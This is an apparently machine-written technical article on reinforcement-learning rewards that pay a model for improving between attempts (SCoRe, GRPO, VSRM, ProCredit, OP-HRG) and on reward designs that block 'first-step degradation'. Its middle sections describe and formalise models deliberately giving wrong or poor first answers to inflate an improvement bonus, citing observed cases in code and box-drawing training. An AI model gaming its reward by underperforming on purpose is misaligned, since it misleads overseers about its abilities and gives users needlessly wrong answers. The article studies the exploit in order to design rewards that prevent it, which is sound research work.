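# Deliberately weak first steps in rewards that pay for improvement, and the reward designs that prevent them

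## Rewards that pay for improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Most scores measure how good a result is, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or how many tests a program passes. Some training schemes also reward improvement. For example, a model drafts an answer, reviews it and writes a second one, and receives a bonus based on how much better the second answer scores than the first. Designers adopted these bonuses because models rewarded only for correctness tend to stop revising. However, the bonus also grows when the first answer is worse, and some training runs have produced models that give a weak first answer and earn the bonus by repairing it.

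### Policies, rewards and groups of samples

A *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions or answers. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation it acts in is all the text so far. An *episode* is one complete run through the task, from the prompt to the last output. The *reward* is a number that a scoring rule gives an output. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, sometimes with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

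Policy-gradient methods search by sampling. The policy writes an output, the scoring rule grades it, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens in that output become more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was poor. "Good" needs a point of comparison, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline:

parameter update ∝ (return − baseline) × ∇ log π(output | prompt)

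Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the output more probable. The difference in brackets is the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the rule step by step and shows why the subtraction does not change the estimate on average. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the terms contributed by a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action average to zero.

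The best baseline is the return that the policy can expect on this prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, doesn't need that network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and calculates each output's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and the policy gets two of eight answers right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used the same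 algorithm to train a reasoning model, drew 16. A similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each sample with the average of the others. These methods usually add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

Plain GRPO is crude at *credit assignment*, which means deciding which steps of an episode to reinforce for which parts of the reward. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward arrives only at the end, every token in a sample receives the same advantage, so the decisive reasoning and the filler around it are reinforced or discouraged together. If a sample contains a first answer and a revision, the tokens of the first answer receive credit or blame for the whole sample.

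### Answering, reviewing and answering again

The standard form of the two-attempt task comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). The model writes a complete solution to a problem, then receives a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks for a rewrite. The instruction is the same whether the first solution was right or wrong, so the model has to work out whether anything needs fixing. During training, a checker with access to the reference answer scores both solutions, giving r1 for the first and r2 for the second. The model has no checker at test time.

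In one of their examples, the model has to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. Its first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4·6·8 = 192 but then gives the wrong remainder, 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

Two rates describe how well a model improves its answers between attempts: the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. The net gain in accuracy is the first rate minus the second, so a model can raise it by correcting more wrong answers or by spoiling fewer right ones.

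Scores can give partial credit. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a program's score is the fraction of its unit tests that pass. In visual grounding, where a model draws a box around something named in a query, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a box around part of an object, such as a mug's handle, criticise the box, and then draw a final one.

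### Why paying for correctness does not teach revision

Without special training, models are bad at correcting their own answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the base model in the mathematics experiments of Kumar and colleagues, solved 52.6% of problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected 4.6% of the problems and changed 15.8% from right to wrong. Smaller models fail differently. When Cho and colleagues prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to correct its code, accuracy rose only from 43.8% to 44.6%, mostly because the model hardly changed anything. Of the second programs that were wrong, 93% were near-copies of the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

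Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to use reinforcement learning to reward a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. They attribute this to two strategies that score equally well on the training problems. A model can learn to find and fix its mistakes, or it can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. A reward for correctness does not favour fixing over repeating. The two attempts become coupled, so whatever improves one improves the other, and the model stops producing the varied second attempts from which it could have learned to revise. They argue that only the fixing strategy carries over to new problems, since a memorised best answer does not help on a problem the model has not seen.

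Fine-tuning the model on examples in which a right solution follows a wrong one did little better. The best of these variants gained 1.8 percentage points between attempts, and many of the fine-tuned models' second attempts contained no edits.

Models also repeat their answers when they are trained only on single attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics questions in one attempt, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning also made publicly available models more repetitive, to varying degrees. The share of distinct answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.6% to 51.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained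 with PPO.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on few answers. If a policy puts probability q(y) on each answer y, two independent draws coincide with probability Σ q(y)², which is at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. A policy that puts 0.9 on one answer will give the same answer twice in at least 81% of pairs. The argument assumes that the second draw doesn't depend on the first, so it covers models that don't use the feedback. It doesn't explain why they don't use it. According to the coupling argument, the reason is that they have never been rewarded for doing so.

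Long-reasoning models also seem to rarely correct their answers, although they appear to check their work constantly. *First Try Matters* (2025) sorted their *reflections*, the text a model writes after reaching its first candidate answer, by effect. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong candidate into a right one.

### SCoRe and the progress bonus

Kumar and colleagues called their solution SCoRe, for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. It has two stages. The opening stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the base model's. The next stage rewards both attempts for correctness and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

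bonus = α · (r2 − r1), with α = 10

Such a term is an *improvement term*, and a reward that contains one is a *difference-based reward*. With binary scores, and ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer | Final answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| right | right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
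| right | wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Repeating the first answer now earns the second attempt at most 1, so it no longer ties with correcting a mistake, which earns 11. Changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 10.

The name is easily confused with the "difference rewards" of multi-agent learning, which subtract from a team's score the score it would have had if a default action had replaced one agent's action. The subtracted score does not depend on the agent's actual action, so the agent cannot raise its reward by lowering it.

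On 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the model trained with SCoRe scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Kumar and colleagues describe this 4.4-point gain as the first significantly positive one for self-correction without outside help. The base model lost 11.2 points between attempts, a difference of 15.6 points. Most of that difference came from the trained model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct, though, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with 9.5% for the base model.

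On code, by contrast, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Training nearly doubled the share of problems repaired, from 7.9% to 15.2%. This is much closer to what people usually mean by self-correction. Self-correction also made better use of computation on mathematics. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, taking a majority vote over independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the budget for first attempts and half for one revision of each raised it by 10.5.

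How much of this is due to the bonus? On MATH, Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with pieces removed.

| Variant | First answer | Final answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| Without the opening stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Removing the bonus lowered final accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, and did not change first-attempt accuracy. The bonus therefore made a modest contribution, though the comparison gives only one figure per variant, with no spread across repeated runs. The opening stage mattered at least as much. Not every form of improvement term prevents coupling. When α was 1 and the first attempt shared in the second attempt's reward (a discount factor of 0.8), the policy collapsed into repeating itself, as it had without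 any bonus.

Two years later, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, repeated SCoRe's training at Microsoft Research on two open models, with the same α of 10 and three training seeds for each. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B. Training Gemma for accuracy alone raised it to 37.0%. Half of SCoRe's training steps give the first answer no reward and pull it towards the base model, which could explain the shortfall without the model deliberately weakening its first answers. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

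The study mainly examined how models respond when someone argues back. When a right answer met a wrong objection, the Qwen model trained with SCoRe ended on the right answer 49.1% of the time, against 53.3% without that training. For the Gemma model, the figures were 28.9% with the training and 25.1% without. The bonus did little to help the models hold a correct position under pressure, whatever it teaches them about reviewing their own work.

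Designers have also applied the idea to images. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) rewards the IoU of a model's final box plus a term for improvement over its initial box, which counts only positive improvements. Mehrab and colleagues also reward a final box for improving on the first.

### The wrong answer that comes first

Suppose a model already knows that 17 × 6 is 102. If it answers 102, reviews its work and answers 102 again, both scores are 1 and the improvement is zero. If it first answers 100, then says it found a mistake and changes the answer to 102, the improvement is 1, which SCoRe's multiplier turns into a ten-point bonus. The final answer is the same in both episodes, so the bonus has only added a mistake at the start. This is *first-step degradation*, in which the policy lowers r1 because doing so increases the improvement term.

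Policy gradients can produce weak first answers without any intent on the model's part, although Cho and colleagues write of a model that "intentionally degrades" its first score, and Mehrab and colleagues of "deliberately poor first answers". Suppose GRPO samples four episodes for the multiplication question and the reward is r2 − r1 alone. Two episodes happen to open with 100 and recover, earning 1 each, and two are right throughout, earning 0. The group average is 0.5, so the episodes with the slip get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Every token in an episode shares its advantage, so the update makes the opening "100" more likely and the opening "102" less likely. After enough updates, the policy regularly gives wrong first answers to questions it can solve. Calling these answers "deliberate" need only mean that the reward caused them.

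This behaviour has occurred in practice. When Cho and colleagues trained small code-writing models with r2 − r1 alone as the reward, training often increased the difference by lowering r1. Abbasloo and Cheng, whose own method also rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, call degrading that answer an "obvious exploit" and say it has happened in their codebase.

It is a case of *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants leads to poor results by the designer's own standard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

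J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner values it less.

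For the two-attempt task, let the proxy reward be r2 − r1 and the true reward be r2, the quality of the final answer. Policy π is right both times, so its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. Policy π′ always starts with a wrong answer and corrects it nine times in ten, so it averages 0.9 on both rewards. The proxy therefore ranks π′ above π, the reverse of the true ranking. If π′ always corrected its answer, the two policies would tie on true reward, and this pair would not count as hacking under the definition. The wrong first answers would still harm anyone who reads them or who deploys the model without the review step to save time. Designers who include r1 in the true reward will call this hacking even if π′ always corrects its answer.

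The definition of unhackability is strict, and almost every imperfect reward fails it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Hackability therefore means that a bad trade exists somewhere among the possible policies, but training may not find it. For a reward based on the difference between two scores, whether training finds it depends on the first score's total weight across all terms and on which tokens receive the bonus. SCoRe credited its bonus only to the second attempt, so the tokens of the first answer earned reward for being right and nothing for being wrong. On MATH, with a multiplier of ten on the improvement, its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, or about two problems out of 164.

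## When a weak first step raises the reward

A weak first answer leaves more room for improvement, but it can also lower the model's reward. The reward may depend directly on the quality of the first answer, and a bad first answer may lead to a worse second one. Weakening the first answer raises the total reward when the gain in the improvement term is larger than these two losses combined.

### The break-even condition

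One formula covers most two-step rewards of this kind:

R = a·r1 + b·r2 + c·(r2 − r1)

Here a is the direct payment for the first step, b is the direct payment for the final step, and c is the size of the improvement term. Collecting the terms gives

R = (a − c)·r1 + (b + c)·r2

The *net weight on the first step* is a − c. If it is negative, each additional point of first-step quality directly lowers the reward by c − a, so a better first answer can raise the reward only by improving the second.

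Let s be the rate at which a better first step raises the expected second score. Raising r1 by a small amount δ then changes the expected reward by

δ · [(a − c) + s·(b + c)]

The change is negative, and degradation pays, when

c − a > s·(b + c)

Dividing by b + c shows that degradation raises the reward when s is below (c − a)/(b + c). If answers are either right or wrong, s is the chance that the second answer is right after a right first answer, minus the chance that it is right after a wrong one.

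For the pure difference r2 − r1, the threshold is 1, so degrading the first answer raises the reward unless the second answer depends completely on the first. If the reward also gives one point for each right answer, the threshold is (c − 1)/(c + 1), where c is the size of the improvement bonus. The threshold is zero for c = 1, a third for c = 2 and 0.82 for c = 10. A larger bonus therefore brings the reward closer to a pure difference, even though right answers still earn points.

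When scores are graded, s can vary along the scale, and the first step that earns the most reward may be mediocre instead of terrible. Suppose a model drawing boxes can reach a final overlap score of 0.9 from any first box that scores at least 0.4, and that below 0.4 the final score falls in proportion to the first. Under the reward r2 − 0.5·r1, a first box scoring 0.9 earns 0.45 in total, one scoring zero earns nothing, and one scoring 0.4 earns 0.7. The total is highest at 0.4 because that is the lowest first score from which the model can still reach 0.9.

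A KL penalty lowers the reward for a deliberately weak first step, but only slightly at ordinary strengths. If the reference model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a policy that always answers it wrongly has a KL divergence from that model of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. In the second stage of SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.01, which would make the minimum penalty about 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

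### A worked example

The table gives the expected total reward in two hypothetical cases, assuming that the training algorithm credits the whole total to both attempts. In the first, the second answer is right with probability 0.9 after a right first answer and 0.3 after a wrong one, so s is 0.6. These are roughly the rates of the code model trained with SCoRe. In the second case, the model can produce the right answer but withholds it on the first attempt. Its second answer is right with probability 0.9 whatever it wrote first, so s is zero.

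| Reward | Degradation pays if s is below | First right (s = 0.6) | First wrong (s = 0.6) | First right (s = 0) | First wrong (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 − r1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| r2 − 0.5·r1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| r1 + r2 + 10·(r2 − r1) | 0.82 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The pure difference and the weights used in SCoRe both favour a wrong first answer, whether the model struggles to recover from mistakes or is only withholding what it knows. The reward r2 − 0.5·r1 favours a right first answer in the first case and a wrong one in the second. If the chance of success after a right first answer is 0.9, this reward favours a wrong first answer once the chance of success after a wrong one exceeds 0.4.

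The formula suggests that the incentive to degrade the first answer grows as the policy gets better at producing a right answer after a wrong one. A difference-based reward is meant to train this ability. A run could therefore start with a reward that favours good first answers and cross the threshold as the model learns to correct itself, even though the reward stays the same.

A competent model is also less likely to discover the exploit. A policy gradient can only reinforce what the policy samples, and a model that knows the answer seldom gets it wrong. If 1% of its first answers are wrong, a group of 16 samples includes a wrong first answer about 15% of the time. But when one does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. Suppose one episode has a wrong first answer, the other fifteen have right ones, and all sixteen end correctly. Under any reward with a negative net weight on the first step,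 the episode with the wrong first answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the bonus, so in such a group a multiplier of 10 produces the same advantages as a multiplier of 2.

### How strongly second answers depend on first ones

The results of Kumar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of s. The rates below are the share of problems that changed from right to wrong divided by the share that started right, and the share that changed from wrong to right divided by the share that started wrong.

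| Model and test | Second answer right after a right first one | Second answer right after a wrong first one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 98% | 15% | 0.83 |
| HumanEval, before training | 91% | 17% | 0.74 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 94% | 32% | 0.62 |

Training lowered the difference s on code, because the model got better at repairing wrong programs, and raised it on mathematics, because the model more often left right answers alone. A lower s strengthens the incentive to degrade the first step, so a model that improves at both repairing wrong answers and keeping right ones can end up on either side of the threshold.

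These differences probably overstate s because they compare different problems. Right first answers come mostly from easy problems, where the second answer would probably be right anyway, while wrong ones come mostly from hard problems. The break-even condition depends on how much a worse first answer would hurt the second answer to the same problem. For a mistake that the model could have avoided, that effect may be close to zero. A designer who estimated s from honest mistakes could conclude that r2 − 0.5·r1 is safe, since every difference in the table exceeds 0.5, but the model could still gain by withholding answers it knows.

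### Which attempt gets the credit

The table of expected rewards assumes that the first attempt is credited with the total reward for the episode. This is true of plain GRPO with one score per episode, and of the method of Cho and colleagues, which multiplies the updates for both answers by a single episode score. With their settings, that score is r2 − 0.5·r1.

In SCoRe, by contrast, only the second attempt receives the bonus. Kumar and colleagues used "only the instantaneous reward", which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so the net weight on the first step is +1. The comparison of 0.9 with 3.3 therefore doesn't apply to SCoRe as they trained it, and its first-answer accuracy on MATH rose, as the formula predicts.

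A positive discount factor γ would let the first attempt share in the bonus. Its return would then be

r1 + γ·(11·r2 − 10·r1)

If the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 after a right first answer and 0.3 after a wrong one, a bonus multiplier of 10 gives the wrong first answer a higher expected return once γ exceeds about 0.29. Kumar and colleagues' run with γ set to 0.8 could not have tested for degradation, because its multiplier was only 1. The return for the first attempt was 0.2·r1 + 1.6·r2, so the net weight on the first step was still positive. With the usual multiplier of 10, the same γ would have given −7·r1 + 8.8·r2, an expected return of 0.92 for a right first answer and 2.64 for a wrong one.

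Crediting SCoRe's improvement bonus only to the second attempt also turns the bonus into a heavier weight on the second answer. Because r1 is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, subtracting 10·r1 works like a baseline and has no effect on the average update. On average, the first attempt is then rewarded with r1 and the second with 11·r2. This follows from the algebra of the policy gradient, and it suggests that a designer could get much the same average update by multiplying r2 by 11 instead of computing a difference.

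The subtraction could still matter outside the gradient. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, it would equal −9 times the checkpoint's first-answer accuracy plus 11 times its second-answer accuracy. A checkpoint with accuracies of 60% and then 64.4% would get 1.68, while one with 55% and then 62% would get 1.87 and be kept, despite being less accurate on both attempts. Choosing checkpoints by second-answer accuracy on held-out problems avoids this.

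### Longer episodes

With more than two steps, a designer might reward every improvement over the step before. For steps scored r1 to rT, the improvement terms add up to

(r2 − r1) + (r3 − r2) + … + (rT − r(T−1)) = rT − r1

When the improvements are added up, every score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores affect the total. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give improvements of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which total 0.7, the same as going straight from 0.2 to 0.9. Getting worse in the middle and then recovering adds nothing to the total, as long as declines lower the reward at the same rate as gains raise it.

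The cancellation leaves the incentive for a weak first step in place, because the first step's score, r1, is still subtracted from the return. From the second step onward, r1 is fixed, and the policy can raise its return only by raising the final score.

Extra rounds of revision can make the problem worse, because they give the policy more chances to recover from a wrong first answer. In the earlier example, a revision succeeds with probability 0.9 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one, a gap of 60 percentage points. If each revision depends only on the answer just before it, the success rates after two revisions are 0.84 and 0.48, and the gap shrinks to 36 points. If the reward is the last score minus half the first, a right first answer gets a higher reward on average with one revision (0.4 versus 0.3), but a wrong first answer gets a higher one with two (0.48 versus 0.34). A reward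 tuned on two-attempt episodes can therefore fail on longer ones.

Unequal weights spoil the cancellation. If the earlier of two improvements counts half as much as the later one, the sum is

0.5·(r2 − r1) + (r3 − r2) = r3 − 0.5·r2 − 0.5·r1

Now the second step has a negative weight as well, and the policy may gain by weakening either one.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards built from differences are much older than language models, and one well-known family of them is provably harmless. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning when the real reward comes late or rarely. Careless shaping can change which behaviour is best. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an example from Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to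 ride in circles near the start.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such failures. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. They also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that lacks this form may change them.

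The proof depends on the value of an action, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. As Klassen's slides show, shaping changes this value to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not the action, so every action available in a state loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

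Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, examined tasks that end after a limited number of steps. For an episode that starts in state s0 and ends in state sN, the differences add up as before:

shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

The policy's actions determine where the episode ends, so they influence Φ(sN), but they can't change Φ(s0) because the starting state is set before the policy acts. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Shaping gives the second state the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this.

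### Where the improvement bonus loses the protection

The two-attempt task fits this framework if the potential is the quality of the latest answer. Before the model has written anything, the potential is some fixed number Φ0. After the first answer it is r1, and after the second it is r2. Without discounting, the differences are

(r1 − Φ0) + (r2 − r1) = r2 − Φ0

The first answer's score cancels out, so the policy can raise the total only by improving the final answer. Keeping r2 at the end breaks Grześ's rule about final potentials, but that helps here because the designer wants to reward the quality of the final answer.

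An improvement bonus contains only the second bracket, the change from the first answer to the second. It therefore subtracts a value that the policy chose through its first answer, which gives the policy an incentive to make that answer worse. Restoring the first bracket, which compares the first answer with Φ0, removes this incentive. For example, let Φ0 be 0.5, and let the second answer's success rate be 0.9 after a right first answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. A right first answer earns 0.5 for itself and then an average of −0.1 for the change, a total of 0.4. A wrong first answer earns −0.5 and then an average of 0.3, a total of −0.2. In the break-even condition, the restored bracket adds c·r1 to the reward, so the improvement term contributes nothing to the net weight.

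A closely related problem appears in research on reward shaping. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) discusses an extension by Wiewiora and colleagues in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The shaped value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the value of an action is reduced more when its potential is high. To behave as it would have without shaping, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. The score of a first answer is this kind of potential, since it depends on both the prompt (the state) and the answer (the action). A language model samples its answers from its learned probabilities and has no separate stage at which to add the score back, so the reward itself has to contain the correction.

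Behboudian and colleagues also examined an earlier method that learned its potential during training from arbitrary advice. Its designers believed that starting the potential at zero made a correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the correction was still needed, and that without it the method could settle on an inferior policy. The original experiments had not revealed the flaw because they used only good advice, which sped up learning. Designers of improvement bonuses can overlook a missing correction in the same way if they check only whether the final answer got better.

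### Rewards for progress at each step

Some newer methods measure progress many times within one episode and reward each change. The timing of the first measurement determines whether they have the same weakness as the improvement bonus.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure the starting point before the policy does anything. They train agents to carry out requests across several applications, such as moving a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turning off two other alarms. Automatic checks determine whether the request has been fulfilled. During training, the researchers rerun these checks after every turn and define progress Φ as the share of checks that pass. The reward for each turn is half the change in Φ, and completing the task adds 1 at the end. An agent that sets the wake-up alarm and turns off one of the other two has passed two of the three checks, so it has earned half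 of 2/3, or 0.33.

One design uses only checks that fail at the outset, so the potential Φ, which measures progress, starts at zero in every episode. The total reward is the reward for success plus half the final progress, so the policy can't increase it by starting badly. If the agent breaks something and repairs it, the loss and the gain cancel. Because the design keeps the final potential, unfinished attempts still earn something for partial progress, but every successful attempt outscores every failed one by at least 1. The best policies provably stay the same when some policy can complete the task with certainty. When none can, the reward may favour partial progress over a higher chance of success. A policy that succeeds half the time and passes 60% of the checks on average would earn an average of 0.80, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and passes 85% would earn 0.825.

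On AppWorld, a simulated set of applications, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks when trained with ProCredit and 66.3% with plain GRPO, each averaged over three training runs. Adding final progress to GRPO's score for the whole episode gave 65.4%. ProCredit uses the same whole-episode score, so its improvement came from crediting progress to the turns that produced it. ProCredit's advantage over the best method that rewarded only success shrank from 4.1 points at this size to 0.2 points for a 35-billion-parameter model.

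When Ma and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95, the 35-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 78.7% to 65.1%. They attribute the drop to a bias towards short episodes, since each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later success. With discounting, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 24 turns instead of 31 on the hardest tasks, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

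Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, apply a similar idea to a single chain of reasoning. Their method, VSRM, is meant to stop models from writing long passages that bring them no closer to an answer. It cuts the reasoning at words such as "however" and "wait", has the model answer five times from each cut, and uses the share of correct answers to estimate the chance of success at that point. VSRM rewards steps that raise this share and penalizes steps that lower it. It rewards a correct final answer separately.

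The first cut comes at least 200 tokens into the reasoning, so that the model can finish restating the problem. The published pseudocode starts with the difference between the second measurement and the first, and it takes both after the policy has begun to write. If A1 is the accuracy at the first cut and later rewards count in full, the tokens before that cut receive roughly

(final accuracy − A1) + final accuracy

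The net weight on A1 is −1 and the weight on final accuracy is 2. By the break-even condition, a worse opening raises the reward if losing one point of accuracy at the first cut lowers final accuracy by less than half a point.

Another feature of VSRM could strengthen this incentive. Most steps leave accuracy unchanged and would earn nothing, so the method also gives them a share of the next change, up to four steps ahead, multiplied by 0.7 for each step of distance. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 after four flat steps, the total reward is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24, or about 2.8. A chain of reasoning that could already produce the right answer at the first cut and every later one earns no step rewards.

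The exploit is possible here in theory, but Yue and colleagues report no sign of it. Stretching out the reasoning before a jump would make answers longer, but training made them shorter. On MATH-500, the 500-problem test set also used for SCoRe, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 4,960 tokens to 2,400, while accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. One possible reason is that the opening mostly restates the problem, so the policy has few ways to weaken it without harming the final answer. Tracking accuracy at the first cut over training would test for the exploit more directly than measuring length.

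Measuring accuracy at the prompt as well, before any reasoning, would prevent a weak first step from raising the reward in VSRM. The differences would then add up to final accuracy minus A0, the model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning, and nothing written in the episode could change A0. A0 would still depend on the model being trained, so a policy that became worse at answering directly would show more improvement from its reasoning, even if its final answers were no better. The gradient would not reinforce that decline, because the update treats A0 as a baseline, but anyone who judged the run by its average improvement could mistake the decline for progress.

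## Comparing the final answer with an outside reference

An improvement term subtracts the score of the policy's own first step, so the policy can raise its reward by doing that step badly. One remedy is to compare the final answer with an *outside reference*, a score that the policy can't lower, such as another model's score on the same question. Work by Mehrab and colleagues on locating parts of objects in images provides the clearest recorded case of the exploit and of a reward under which it disappeared.

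### A first box that collapsed

OP-HRG (Object-Part Hierarchical Reflective Grounding) trains a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct-4B, to answer in a fixed sequence of steps. When asked to locate a mug's handle, the model first decides that a handle is a part and draws a box around the whole mug. It then draws a box around the handle, criticises that box, states whether it needs adjusting, and draws the final one.

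The main score for a box is its IoU with the true box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The measure is strict, so two boxes of equal size that share half their area score only a third.

Training used GRPO with four outputs per query and 16 queries per step, for up to 1,300 steps. About 7,000 of the training queries concerned general objects and about 1,200 concerned parts. To test their reward design, Mehrab and colleagues trained one version with a simple improvement term:

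max(0, r2 − r1)

Here r1 and r2 are the IoU scores of the first and final boxes, and the maximum turns a negative difference into zero. The first box's IoU rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero. Mehrab and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to draw poor first boxes because they increased the difference between the two scores.

The timing fits the break-even condition, under which the exploit starts to increase the reward once the model can recover from a bad first box. The image stays in the model's context throughout, so after a bad first box the model still has all the information it needs for the final one.

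This is one training curve. Mehrab and colleagues introduce the run as a test of two features, the outside reference and the direct reward for the first box, but the only change they describe is removing the reference. They don't say clearly whether the first box still earned its own reward.

### Adding another model's score

The full version of the reward brings in SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a short phrase names. Before training, Mehrab and colleagues ran SAM3 on every training query and stored the IoU of its box with the true one. With B for this stored score, the improvement term becomes

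max(0, r2 − max(r1, B))

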